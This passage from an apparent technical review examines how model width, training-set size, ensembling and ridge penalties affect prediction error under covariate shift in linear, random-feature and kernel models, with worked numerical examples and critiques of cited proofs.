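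*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) reaches a compatible result for models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, where the error depends on the covariances of the two sets but not on their means. If the real data have equal variance in every direction, the best synthetic covariance is proportional to the real one. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) keeps the source and target covariances separate in ridge regression with transfer, and splits the error exactly into one bias term and two variance terms. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies the lowest error that any estimator can guarantee, and attains it by optimising a linear transformation of the problem before fitting.

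*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random feature models for financial forecasting, reports that few precise analyses exist of error outside the training distribution. It also argues that changes in the relation between input and label deserve at least as much attention as covariate shift, and cites evidence that they may be more common in tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders can alter the relation. A high effective rank offers no protection against such changes.

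## What adding parameters does when the input dimension is fixed

Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that enlarging a linear model also changes the distribution of its data. Random feature models avoid this problem because their random first layer can have any number of units, regardless of the input dimension.

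In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) worked out the exact error of such a model under covariate shift. The model has N hidden units and is trained on n examples with p input features each (n₁, m and n₀ in the paper). The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model has N trained weights, so it reaches the interpolation threshold at N = n.

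The inputs are Gaussian, and the test covariance can differ from the training covariance in any way. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and the true weights are random, with the same spread in every direction. p, n and N grow without limit while the ratios p/n and N/n stay fixed. In this limit the model can learn only linear functions of the inputs, and many nonlinear labelling rules give the same error as a linear one. Simulations with 512 inputs agree closely with the formulas.

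### Harder and easier shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues compare shifts using the training variances vᵢ and the test variances sᵢ along the same directions. They call one shift easier than another if its total test variance is no larger and the ratio of its sᵢ to the other shift's sᵢ never falls as vᵢ rises. They call a shift easy if it is easier than no shift. An easy shift moves test variance towards directions that varied a lot in training, where the model can best learn the weights, while a hard shift moves it towards directions that varied little.

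Their standard example has two training variances. With the parameter α = 2, a third of the directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance 1/2, so the average is 1. Each test variance is proportional to the training variance vᵢ raised to a power θ, rescaled to keep the average at 1. There is no shift when θ = 1, an easy shift when θ > 1 and a hard shift when θ < 1.

Ordinary linear regression with n > p + 1 has no bias, and its error is

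σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × (average of sᵢ/vᵢ).

For θ = 0, every test variance is 1, so the ratios are 1/2 for a third of the directions and 2 for the rest, and the multiplier is their average, 1.5. For θ = 2, the test variances are 8/3 and 1/6, the ratios are 4/3 and 1/3, and the multiplier drops to 0.67. For θ = −1, the multiplier is 1.83.

Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked as easier or harder. In one of the paper's examples, the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and two shifts change them to (0.04, 0.12, 0.6, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.04, 0.12, 0.6). Which shift gives the higher error depends on the network's width and activation function. Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove bounds for shifts that are neither easy nor hard, provided the total variance is unchanged and the label noise is low. For the second shift, these bounds are too loose to be much help, placing the error between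 0.86 and 15 times the in-distribution error.

### The activation function as a ridge penalty

A hidden unit's output is the sum of a part that is linear in the input and a remainder, which behaves like independent noise in the high-dimensional limit. With many units, the remainders of two different examples are almost perpendicular, so they add little to the off-diagonal entries of the matrix that the minimum-norm formula inverts. They add a constant to the diagonal, just as a ridge penalty would. Many minor directions had the same effect in linear regression, but here the activation function produces them.

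An infinitely wide network with no explicit penalty therefore predicts as well as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty λ = pω, if the average input variance is the same in training and testing. The constant ω measures how nonlinear the activation function is. It is zero for a linear activation and 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, for ReLU with inputs of average variance 1. Any explicit penalty, suitably rescaled, adds to this penalty.

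The penalty sets a level κ that separates the directions the model learns from those it mostly misses. Past the interpolation threshold, and without an explicit penalty, κ solves

Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) + pω/κ = n.

On average, the model recovers a fraction vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) of the true weight in direction i. When the average variance does not change, the bias is sᵢ(κ/(vᵢ + κ))² averaged over all directions.

### What width changes

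The width N does not appear in the equation for κ, so widening the network past the threshold leaves the bias exactly where it was. All the improvement comes from the variance. Rearranged, Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula for the shifted error without an explicit penalty is

A + B × n/(N − n),

where A and B depend on the shift, the noise, the activation function and the ratio p/n, but not on the width. A is the error of an infinitely wide network. The other term is the double-descent peak, which is infinite at N = n and falls to B at N = 2n and to a tenth of B at N = 11n. Since B is never negative, more width never raises the error past the threshold, whatever the test covariance.

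The table gives the errors for the two-variance example with ReLU, twice as many examples as inputs and noise of variance 0.1. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| Shift | Multiplier in linear regression | N = 2n | N = 11n | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 (easy) | 0.67 | 0.348 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| θ = 1 (none) | 1 | 0.412 | 0.139 | 0.109 |
| θ = 0 (hard) | 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.162 |
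| θ = −1 (harder) | 1.83 | 0.572 | 0.236 | 0.198 |

The gap between the shifted and the in-distribution error also shrinks as width increases. For θ = −1 it falls from 0.160 at N = 2n to 0.089 at unlimited width. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove this for any two shifts that their ordering can compare, and describe wide models as more robust because the gap is smaller. However, the ratio of the shifted to the in-distribution error rises from 1.39 to 1.82 in this example, because increasing the width reduces the in-distribution error by a larger proportion. Both errors are linear in n/(N − n), so as the width varies each is also a linear function of the other.

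Linear regression does slightly better than any of these networks. With twice as many examples as inputs, its error is 0.1 times the multiplier, which is 0.100 without a shift and 0.183 for θ = −1. Linear regression has p parameters and no bias, while even the infinitely wide network has a ridge penalty that is too strong for this amount of noise. The theorem only compares over-parameterised networks with one another, so it doesn't show that they beat a small model of the right form.

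### Why averaging several networks has the same effect

Whether the peak comes from variance depends on how bias and variance are defined. In the analysis of linear regression, bias was the error of the fit to noise-free labels. Tripuraneni and colleagues define bias as the error of the prediction averaged over training sets, label noise and random first layers, a definition Adlam and Pennington had argued for in work without distribution shift. If only label noise counts as a source of variance, part of the peak counts as bias.

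They then split the variance by its source. The part that becomes infinite at the threshold comes from the interaction between the choice of training examples and the random first layer. It is present even when the labels have no noise, though noise makes it larger. Averaging over either source removes it, for example by training many networks with different first layers on the same data and averaging their predictions.

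Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a stronger result in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. An infinite ensemble of random feature models, each with more features than training examples and fitted without a regularisation penalty, makes the same prediction as a single infinitely wide model at every test point. The proof does not assume Gaussian features. Because their predictions match, the ensemble and the single model have the same error on every test distribution, so the ensemble is no more robust to distribution shift.

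By the formula above, averaging K networks of width N divides the peak term by K, giving (B/K) × n/(N − n). A single network of width KN has the same total number of features but a smaller peak term, B × n/(KN − n). With the shift θ = −1, an ensemble of five networks of width 2n has an error of 0.273, compared with 0.240 for a single network of width 10n. With five networks of width 20n, the difference is about 0.0002.

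*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, without distribution shift, one large model is at least as good as an ensemble with the same total number of features, if each uses its best ridge penalty. Dern and colleagues found that, on a housing dataset with 12,000 training examples, ensembles of ordinary three-layer neural networks did about as well as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters.

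Dern and colleagues show that disagreement within an over-parameterised ensemble measures how much one member's prediction would be expected to change if that member were made infinitely wide. Practitioners often treat such disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. It matches a standard measure of uncertainty when the features are Gaussian, but the two differed considerably in the paper's experiments with ReLU features.

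### Label noise and the scale of the inputs

A harder shift always increases the bias if the average input variance stays the same, but it is certain to increase the total error only if the noise variance σ² is at most ω. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a counterexample with four times as many inputs as examples, 16 times as many hidden units as examples, and training variances of 4 and 1/4. As the shift gets easier, the error falls when σ² = 0.25 but rises when σ² = 4.

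This happens because noise does not affect all weights equally. Per unit of test variance, noise in direction i adds error proportional to vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)², which is largest where vᵢ equals κ. In the counterexample, κ is about 3.75, so noise adds about four times as much error per unit of test variance in the high-variance directions as in the low-variance ones, and an easy shift puts more test variance on the high-variance directions. In the table's example, κ is 0.28, and noise adds about twice as much error per unit in the low-variance directions as in the others. This also explains why Mallinar and colleagues, whose analysis concentrated on the variance, could find malignant shifts towards the high-variance directions.

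The other conditions concern scale. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, the shorter NeurIPS 2021 paper by the same three researchers, covers only shifts that leave the average input variance unchanged. Standardising the inputs keeps this variance roughly constant, as do the normalisation layers in many networks. The longer paper drops the restriction, and some of the results then fail for some activation functions.

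The activation x·exp(−x²) is almost linear for small inputs and flattens out for larger ones. If the average variance is 1 in training and 0.25 in testing, the linear part of each hidden unit therefore responds 2.8 times as strongly to the test inputs. The model then multiplies each true weight by 2.8vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ). As κ falls, this factor reaches 1, where the bias in that direction is zero, and then rises above 1, so the bias returns. Different directions reach 1 at different values of κ, so the total bias can rise and fall more than once.

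Without an explicit penalty, this can happen only below the threshold, because κ is constant beyond it. With a penalty, κ keeps falling as the network widens. In an example with this activation and a fixed penalty of 0.1, both the bias and the total error rose with width well past the threshold. This cannot happen in a ReLU network, because the linear part of ReLU has the same slope at every input scale.

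Apart from this case, the results seem fairly robust to a penalty. The proofs for the variance and the gap assume no penalty, but the paper's calculations with a small penalty show the same decline. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for the same kind of model under covariate shift when it is trained for a limited time by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

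### A shift that matters only at test time

In the proportional limit, the in-distribution error never goes to zero because the number of examples per input dimension stays fixed. Hao and colleagues study a regime where this error does go to zero. They use ReLU random features, the minimum-norm fit, and training inputs that satisfy a version of the conditions for benign overfitting. The labelling rule can be nonlinear, provided the random features can represent it almost perfectly.

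Each test input has the form x + δ, where δ is a random vector with mean zero, independent of x and of the label noise. The labelling rule stays the same, and the shift can only add variance. Hao and colleagues measure the error under the worst distribution of δ within limits set by a constant τ.

They prove that the in-distribution excess error goes to zero as the sample grows, while the shifted excess error stays above a constant multiple of

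σ²τ(p/N + q),

where q is the minor directions' share of the total training variance. Their upper bound contains the same terms plus two more. One grows with the steepness of the labelling rule and the other is a constant multiple of σ²τ, and neither depends on the width. If q is 0.9, the bracket falls from 1.9 at N = p to 1.0 at N = 10p and 0.91 at N = 100p. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in width, and no width can push the error below the floor set by q.

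As in linear regression, the fitted noise barely affects predictions on new inputs from the training distribution. Adding δ to an input changes the prediction by roughly δ times the slope of the fitted function, and a function that passes through noisy labels has slopes unrelated to the true rule. The part of this unwanted slope that points along the training inputs would also exist in an infinitely wide network, and it produces the floor.

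The rest of the slope, the term p/N, comes from using a finite number of hidden units. Each unit responds to its own random direction, and these directions average out better with more units. Ensembling also reduces this term, because the leftover slopes of two independently drawn first layers are unrelated. Averaging K networks divides the p/N term by K but does not change the floor, so ensembling has almost no benefit once N is much larger than p.

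The argument requires δ to be independent of the individual inputs. An adversary who knows the model can violate this condition by choosing δ for each input to point along the unwanted slope. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that over-parameterisation makes models more vulnerable to such attacks, and stress that natural shifts behave differently. They also contrast their result with papers arguing that larger models may rely more easily on spurious features, but Hao and colleagues do not model such features.

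### How strong a shift the theorem needs

The theorem requires p to be at least n⁴ and N to be at least p, so 100 examples require at least 100 million input dimensions and as many hidden units. The proof reaches the lower bound by adding variance of about τT/n to every minor direction, where T is the total variance of the training inputs. The shift δ then adds a total variance of at least τpT/(2n), which is 500,000τT for 100 examples and 100 million input dimensions. δ is therefore far longer than the original input x, although it is modest in any single direction.

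The proof approximates the effect of δ by the slope of the network at x, which is hard to justify when δ is so much longer than x. The stated limits on the shift also allow a δ this long only if the largest minor variance is of order T/n. This condition holds for one of the paper's two example covariances, in which the variances fall slowly as a power of the index. In the other, all the minor variances are close to T/p. The limits then keep δ so small in the minor directions that the extra noise error from the shift goes to zero, and the lower bound does not follow.

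The simulations don't settle the matter, because they are far from the theorem's regime. They use 40 examples, 40 input dimensions and a shift of variance 4 in every direction, with linear and nonlinear labelling rules. The loss under shift fell as width increased, and averaging two networks helped most when they were narrow, as the theorem predicts. But the label noise had a variance of only 0.000025, so fitting it can hardly explain a sizeable loss. The decline more likely comes from a fall in the variance due to the random first layer, which is present even without label noise.

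Hao and colleagues also compared photographs with drawings, clip art and infographics, using features from a trained image network. The variances differed substantially between these domains, especially the largest variances. This is evidence of a large shift, but the theorem's constant error comes from the small variances. The comparison also matches variances by rank, so it does not measure how much drawings vary along a given direction of variation in the photographs.

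### Two regimes and one width effect

| | Tripuraneni and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relative sizes | n, p and N in fixed proportion | p at least n⁴, N at least p |
| Inputs | Gaussian | light-tailed, with independent components |
| Shift | any test covariance | independent noise added to each input |
| In-distribution excess error | stays positive | goes to zero |
| Precision | exact in the limit | up to unknown constants |
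| Part that shrinks with width | n/(N − n) | p/N |

In the last row, the exact formula requires the network's width N to be large compared with the number of examples, while Hao and colleagues' bound requires it to be large compared with the number of inputs. The size of the shift accounts for the difference. For ReLU, the coefficient B grows in proportion to the total test variance. If the shift multiplies that total by about τp/n, the width term becomes n/N times τp/n, which is τp/N. Neither theorem covers both regimes, so this is only a consistency check, but it makes Hao and colleagues' term more credible than their proof does alone.

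It also indicates when extra width helps. If the total test variance is similar to that in training, a network with ten or twenty times as many random features as training examples already has nearly all the benefit that width can give. If the shift adds a lot of variance in directions the training data barely covered, the gains continue to a greater width, but the lowest error that widening can achieve is also higher.

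## When more training data helps and when it does not

In the formula α(k/n) + β(n/R_k), the number of training examples n divides the first term and multiplies the second. More examples give better estimates of the k major weights. But an interpolating model also has to fit the noise in every new label, and it stores that noise in a fixed set of minor directions. So the error can rise if the training set grows while the model stays the same.

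### The best sample size depends on the test distribution

Suppose there are 10 major directions and the effective rank is 20,000. The table gives the predicted variance, in units of the label noise, for three sample sizes and three test populations.

| Training examples n | No shift | α = 2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.201 | 0.020 |
| 447 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
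| 2,000 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.201 |

The best sample size depends on the test population. Without a shift, the variance is lowest near 447 examples. It is lowest near 2,000 if the test inputs vary twice as much in the major directions and a tenth as much in the minor ones, and near 100 under the opposite shift. Going from 447 to 2,000 examples more than doubles the in-distribution variance but more than halves the variance under the first shift. Choosing the sample size by in-distribution error alone would therefore give too few examples for the first shift and too many for the opposite one.

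In general the minimum lies at n = √(αkR_k/β). A shift towards the major directions moves it to a larger n, because fitted noise then adds less to the test error and errors in the major weights add more.

These numbers are rough. The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues gives each term only up to a constant, so the true minima could lie at a multiple of the values above. The formula is also accurate only when n is well below R_k. With 20,000 minor directions of equal variance, the exact expression for the noise stored in them is close to n/(R_k − n). This gives 0.11 at 2,000 examples, where the approximation gives 0.10, but 1.0 at 10,000 examples, where the approximation gives 0.5. The formula also leaves out the bias in the major directions, which falls as n grows because the implicit penalty T is spread over more examples. When the labels contain little noise, the falling bias can outweigh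 the rising variance, so more data helps.

### The peak at n = p

The rise in the table leads up to a peak. For inputs of equal variance, the variance formulas behind double descent are symmetric in n and p, so the peak also appears when the number of features is fixed and the sample grows. With 100 features, the variance is about 1 at 50 examples, 10 at 90, 11 at 110 and 1 again at 200. Quadrupling a sample of 50 therefore does not reduce the variance, and stopping at 90 raises it about tenfold.

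*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this sample-wise double descent with a large, fixed input dimension, and adds that the bias can also rise with n when the true relation is nonlinear and the model is linear. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) distinguishes "peaking", where the error reaches a maximum and then improves, from "dipping", where it reaches a minimum and then gets worse. The rise in error after the minimum at 447 examples is peaking, because the error falls again once examples outnumber features, but it would look like dipping in an experiment that stopped at a few thousand examples.

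Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, found that the double descent peak in error remains when the test data change. They trained linear models to remove noise from CIFAR images and tested them on STL10 (photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers). The variance term in their error formula is the test noise multiplied by the squared length of the fitted weights. This term does not depend on the test images, so changing the images raises or lowers the error curve but does not move the peak. The predicted errors were within 1% of the measured errors when the images were first reduced to between 25 and 150 principal components. On unreduced images the predictions were less accurate, but the curve had the same shape. In a classification test where both the inputs and the target rule changed, the peak in squared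 error did not always appear in the accuracy.

The location of the error peak depends on how many weights the new data must determine. In *Double Double Descent*, Dar and Baraniuk (2020) analysed a linear model that copies some weights from a related task and fits only the rest, the free weights. With Gaussian inputs of equal variance, its error is infinite when the numbers of free weights and examples differ by at most one. With 100 examples and 100 free weights, for instance, copying 50 of those weights reduces the error from infinity to about twice the sum of the label noise and the squared error in the copied weights. Copying helps here even if the source task is only moderately similar, though a poor enough source would cancel the gain.

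### Tuning the penalty removes the rise

An explicit penalty λ adds to T, which lowers the variance. In the example with 2,000 examples and no shift, setting λ = T quarters the contribution from the minor directions, so the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.030. This is below 0.045, the lowest value that the unpenalised model reaches before the peak. The total penalty per example is also smaller than it was at 447 examples without λ, so the major weights shrink less.

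Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved that if the ridge penalty is tuned for the test distribution, error on that distribution never rises as the number of training examples per feature grows. The result holds for any change in the covariance of the inputs and any change in the relation between input and label, and it does not require the true relation to be linear. The tuned penalty may be negative, down to a limit set by the training data.

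The reason is visible in their error formula. Let κ again be the level that separates the directions a model learns from those it mostly misses. For ridge regression it satisfies

λ = κ(n − Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)).

Once κ is given, the sample size enters the shifted error in only one place. The error has the form

a + b/(n − q),

where a, b and q depend on κ and the two populations but not on n, and b is never negative. Suppose a practitioner adds one training example and raises λ by κ. The level κ then stays the same, so on average the model learns the same fraction of each true weight as before, but it averages the noise over one more example and its error falls. The best penalty for the larger sample must do at least as well as this one. The argument never uses the direction of the shift, which is why the theorem can allow any.

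The guarantee is limited in practice. It applies to the penalty that an oracle would choose, and Patil and colleagues give no way to find that penalty from data. It also holds in the limit where n and p grow in proportion and the training variances stay away from zero, so it does not strictly cover populations whose minor variances vanish. Even if the error never rises with more data, it may level off. If the relation between input and label has changed, some of the error usually remains however large the sample.

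They tested the pattern on MNIST, using 1,000 random features to predict each digit's value as a number from 0 to 9. The training sets grew from 25 to 200 images. They made the shift increasingly severe by removing the digit 4 from the test set, then 3, then 2, then 1. The error of the best-tuned model fell steadily with sample size at every level of shift, including none. This is a mild test, because 200 examples are far below the threshold of 1,000, where a badly tuned model would perform worst.

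They prove a partial converse for badly tuned penalties, but only when there is no shift and the inputs have equal variance. For any fixed positive penalty per example, some combination of noise level and sample size makes the error rise as data are added. The table shows one such case, calculated from their formulas, with 1,000 features of variance 1, true weights of squared length 1 and label noise of variance 1. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1.

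| Training examples n | Weak penalty, λ = 0.1n | Best penalty, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| 800 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

With the weak penalty, increasing the training set from 200 to 800 examples raises the error of a model that was already poor. Variance causes the rise, while bias falls throughout. The theorem as printed swaps bias and variance, but the paper's formulas make clear which is which. If the true weights are spread evenly over the directions, a change in the test covariance only multiplies both columns by the average test variance, so the same rise would appear after a covariate shift.

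### How many examples a shift demands

Tuning the penalty in this way keeps extra data from doing harm, but it does not show how much data is enough. With k major directions, the bound of Tang and colleagues requires a sample of order k if the test inputs vary along those directions much as the training inputs do, and of order k³ if most of the test variance lies along a single one. Ignoring constants, 10 major directions require 10 examples in the first case and 1,000 in the second, while 100 directions require 100 and a million.

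The gap arises because the test error averages over directions. When the test inputs resemble the training inputs, a bad estimate in one of the k directions does limited damage, but when nearly all the test variance lies along one direction, the estimate in that direction has to be good. The proof needs k³ samples, though Tang and colleagues do not show that a smaller sample must fail.

The theorem also requires n to be smaller than (λ + T) divided by the largest minor variance, and this ratio never exceeds R_k. With 100 major directions and the hardest kind of shift, the minor directions would need an effective rank in the millions before any sample size satisfied both conditions.

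For some shifts, more data hardly helps. In Tang and colleagues' example where ridge regression does no better than a 1/√n error rate, the training population has about √n minor directions, each with variance about 1/√n. With a penalty of √n, the error falls in proportion to 1/n on test inputs that vary only along the major directions, but on test inputs that vary equally in all directions it stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance however large n becomes. Even at the 1/√n rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times the data.

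### Which examples to collect

So far the extra examples have come from the same population as the old ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) studied what happens when the training population can also change. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of features defined by a similarity function between inputs. It also describes very wide neural networks whose features barely change during training.

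They write the shifted error as the in-distribution error plus a term for the mismatch. Without label noise, the mismatch term is

uᵀMu,

where u lists the parts of the target function that the model has not yet learned, and M compares the two populations. M starts from the average product of each pair of features over the test inputs. For a linear model whose populations share their principal directions, these averages are simply the ratios sᵢ/vᵢ. M then subtracts a multiple of the identity matrix, so it can have negative as well as positive eigenvalues. When u lies mainly along the negative ones, the shift lowers the error. More data usually shrinks u, and with it both the harm and the benefit.

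The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. But for a linear kernel, the result agrees with the formula Patil and colleagues later proved, and it matched simulations with real images.

One of those simulations used 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines. Canatar and colleagues kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted the test probability of each image to make the predicted error as low or as high as possible. The test errors of networks with 2,000 units per layer followed the predicted curves in both cases. They then fixed a uniform test distribution and optimised the training distribution for a training set of 30 examples. The resulting distribution favoured typical digits, close to the centre of their class, and gave a lower test error than uniform sampling, even though uniform sampling matches the test distribution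 exactly.

With 30 examples a model can learn only the coarse difference between an eight and a nine, and unusual digits mostly use up examples on details it cannot yet learn. Those details matter with a larger sample, and the best training distributions became flatter as the sample grew. A distribution optimised for a small sample could do worse than others on a large one. This is more a demonstration than a practical method, since the optimisation used the labels of all 1,000 images and the exact test distribution. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) relaxes the need for the exact test distribution by choosing the training distribution that gives the lowest average error over a family of possible test distributions. The paper reports large gains over training on a fixed distribution.

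A linear example makes the trade-off exact. The test inputs vary equally in 120 directions, and the target depends on 60 of them, with about 99.5% of its squared weight on the first 40. The training inputs vary in only the first m directions. Without noise or a penalty, Canatar and colleagues' formula gives these errors, as a fraction of the signal:

| Directions m that vary in training | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
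|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With 40 examples, training on the narrow population with m = 40 works much better than training on the one that matches the test inputs. The narrow population leaves out 20 directions that carry almost no signal, so every example helps to estimate the weights that matter. However, more data from the same population cannot remove the last 0.005 of error, because those inputs contain no information about the missing directions. At m = 30, the error that cannot be removed is a quarter of the signal.

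With label noise, an unpenalised model's error peaks when the number of training examples equals m, here 40, so the advice for that sample size changes. The best ridge penalty removes the peak, and narrowing the training population lets the model pass it with fewer examples.

### More data can change which features a network uses

In all of these models, the features are fixed in advance and data only improve their weights. A deep network can also switch from one feature to another. Some of these features may be spurious, meaning they correlate with the label in training but do not determine it. Networks tend to prefer simple features, which is known as simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the strength of this preference depends on the amount of data.

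They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. The expected length, apart from a constant, is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average extra bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples. The first part is paid once and the second for every example. A simple, inaccurate rule therefore wins on small samples and a complicated, accurate one on large samples. The switch comes when N equals the difference in model cost divided by the difference in cost per label.

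Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is at least 5, and its shape determines the answer. Each image belongs to one of two environments, which pair colours and labels in opposite ways.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. A colour rule is quick to learn, but correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule took 810 more bits to describe, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,000 examples. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. More data helps in this case because shape still predicts the label when the mix of environments changes.

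The second experiment has the opposite result. The environments are balanced, so colour alone is useless, and 15% of the labels are flipped, which limits a shape rule to 85% accuracy. Each image also carries a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment and combine it with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. This saves about 0.61 bits per label over the shape rule but takes many examples to learn. The network relied on shape most at intermediate sample sizes. With more data it relied on the watermarks instead, which would not help in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

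To predict the switch points, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss each network incurred before learning the feature and used the total as the feature's description length. They then trained ordinary networks on the full data and found the sample size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. With noisier colours, networks stopped relying on colour at smaller sample sizes, and noisier shape labels had the same effect on shape. With more watermark patterns, networks continued to rely on shape up to larger sample sizes.

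The agreement is impressive, but the prediction already uses a good deal of information about the networks, because the description lengths come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The theory adds an account of how the features compete. The networks had two hidden layers and about 850,000 parameters, more than the 280,000 images in the full collection, and the features were designed to be cleanly separable. Real features overlap, and even in this experiment the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

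The second experiment does not contradict the theorem that more data never hurts a well-tuned ridge regression. The theorem assumes a penalty tuned on the test distribution, whereas these networks used a fixed weight decay and had only training-like data. A penalty chosen for the new environment could limit a linear model's reliance on the unreliable cue as the sample grew. Marty and colleagues point out that a small training set can have a similar effect, because the watermark rule does not yet improve the fit enough to justify its added complexity.

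Whether more data helps depends on which feature best predicts the training labels. If the reliable feature predicts them best but is harder to learn, more examples favour it. If an environment-specific cue adds accuracy, enough examples from the same environments will favour the cue. Examples from more varied environments make such cues less accurate, so the model switches to the reliable feature sooner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on diverse data also helps, by making complex reliable features easier to learn. By the same reasoning, it could make complex unreliable features easier to learn too. Their experiments do not show which effect is larger, because every network started from random weights.

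## How strong an explicit penalty should be under shift

Tuning λ for the test distribution ensures that more data never raises the error of ridge regression under shift. This guarantee does not specify the best λ, which depends partly on how much penalty the data already supply.

### The total penalty

In benign overfitting, the major weights behave as if under a penalty of λ + T, where T is the total variance of the minor directions. Patil and colleagues use a more exact version of this sum. Their total penalty μ is the level κ from the earlier sections, and its equation can be rearranged as

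κ = λ/n + (1/n) Σ κvᵢ/(vᵢ + κ).

The first term is the chosen penalty per training example, and the second is the penalty that the data induce. κ appears on both sides because each direction's contribution depends on the total penalty, κ. A direction with variance far below κ contributes about vᵢ, and one with variance far above κ contributes about κ. With k major directions, the sum is close to T + kκ. If k is small compared with n, κ is about (λ + T)/n, which is the earlier result.

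Without an explicit penalty (λ = 0), a model with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features of variance 1 has κ = 1. On average, it recovers a fraction vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) of each true weight, which is half in this case. If there are more examples than features, still with λ = 0, κ is zero and there is no shrinkage.

A negative λ removes some of the induced penalty. It lowers the usual ridge objective for larger weight vectors, so the objective has no minimum when features outnumber examples. The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y still gives a definite answer as long as λ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. In the example, this limit is about −172, where κ falls to 0.41 and the model recovers 71% of each weight. However, the variance grows without bound as λ approaches the limit.

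### When the best penalty ignores the test inputs

Suppose the true weights are random and uncorrelated, with the same spread in every direction and an expected squared length of α². Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is then

λ = pσ²/α²

for every test covariance. Per training example, this is the aspect ratio p/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio α²/σ². With 2,000 features, α² = 1 and noise of variance 0.05, the best λ is 100.

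In the proof, the derivative of the shifted error with respect to λ is a positive factor times λα² − pσ², and the test covariance appears only in that factor. The error therefore falls until λ reaches pσ²/α² and rises afterwards, whichever directions the test inputs vary in. This also holds for a finite sample and has a Bayesian explanation. If the weights and the noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with this penalty gives the mean of the true weights conditional on the training data. That mean is the best estimate in every direction, so it remains the best however much each direction counts in the test error.

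In this case a practitioner can tune λ by cross-validation on training data and use the same λ after any covariate shift. The error at the best penalty still depends on the shift, because direction i contributes (α²/p) × sᵢκ/(vᵢ + κ) to it.

The assumption is strong, and Patil and colleagues themselves call it generally unrealistic. It also conflicts with benign overfitting, which requires the signal to lie mostly in a few major directions. For a fixed weight vector, or a random one with unequal spread, the best penalty generally depends on the test population.

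### When the best penalty is negative

The best explicit penalty can be negative even without a shift. Patil and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez that found this on real data. This can happen when features outnumber examples, noise is low and the signal lies mainly along high-variance directions. The induced penalty then shrinks well-estimated weights more than the noise justifies.

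Patil and colleagues find that under covariate shift, the best penalty λ is never negative when there are fewer features than examples. The unpenalised fit already has no bias, so a negative λ would only add bias and variance.

When there are more features than examples and the test inputs have equal variance in every direction, the best ridge penalty λ is positive. The excess error in this case is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the linear combination of training inputs closest to the true weights, and every ridge solution is also such a combination. Moving λ away from zero in either direction therefore increases the bias slightly, but a positive λ also reduces the variance.

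In the second case, the training inputs have equal variance and the test inputs do not. The best λ is negative if

(test variance along w)/(average test variance) > 1 + (σ²/‖w‖²) × (p/(p − n))³,

where w is the true weight vector. (The printed version divides the signal terms by p but not the noise term. The form here follows from the paper's error formula.) The shrinkage error lies along w, whereas fitted noise spreads over all directions. When test inputs vary more along w, shrinkage becomes more costly relative to noise.

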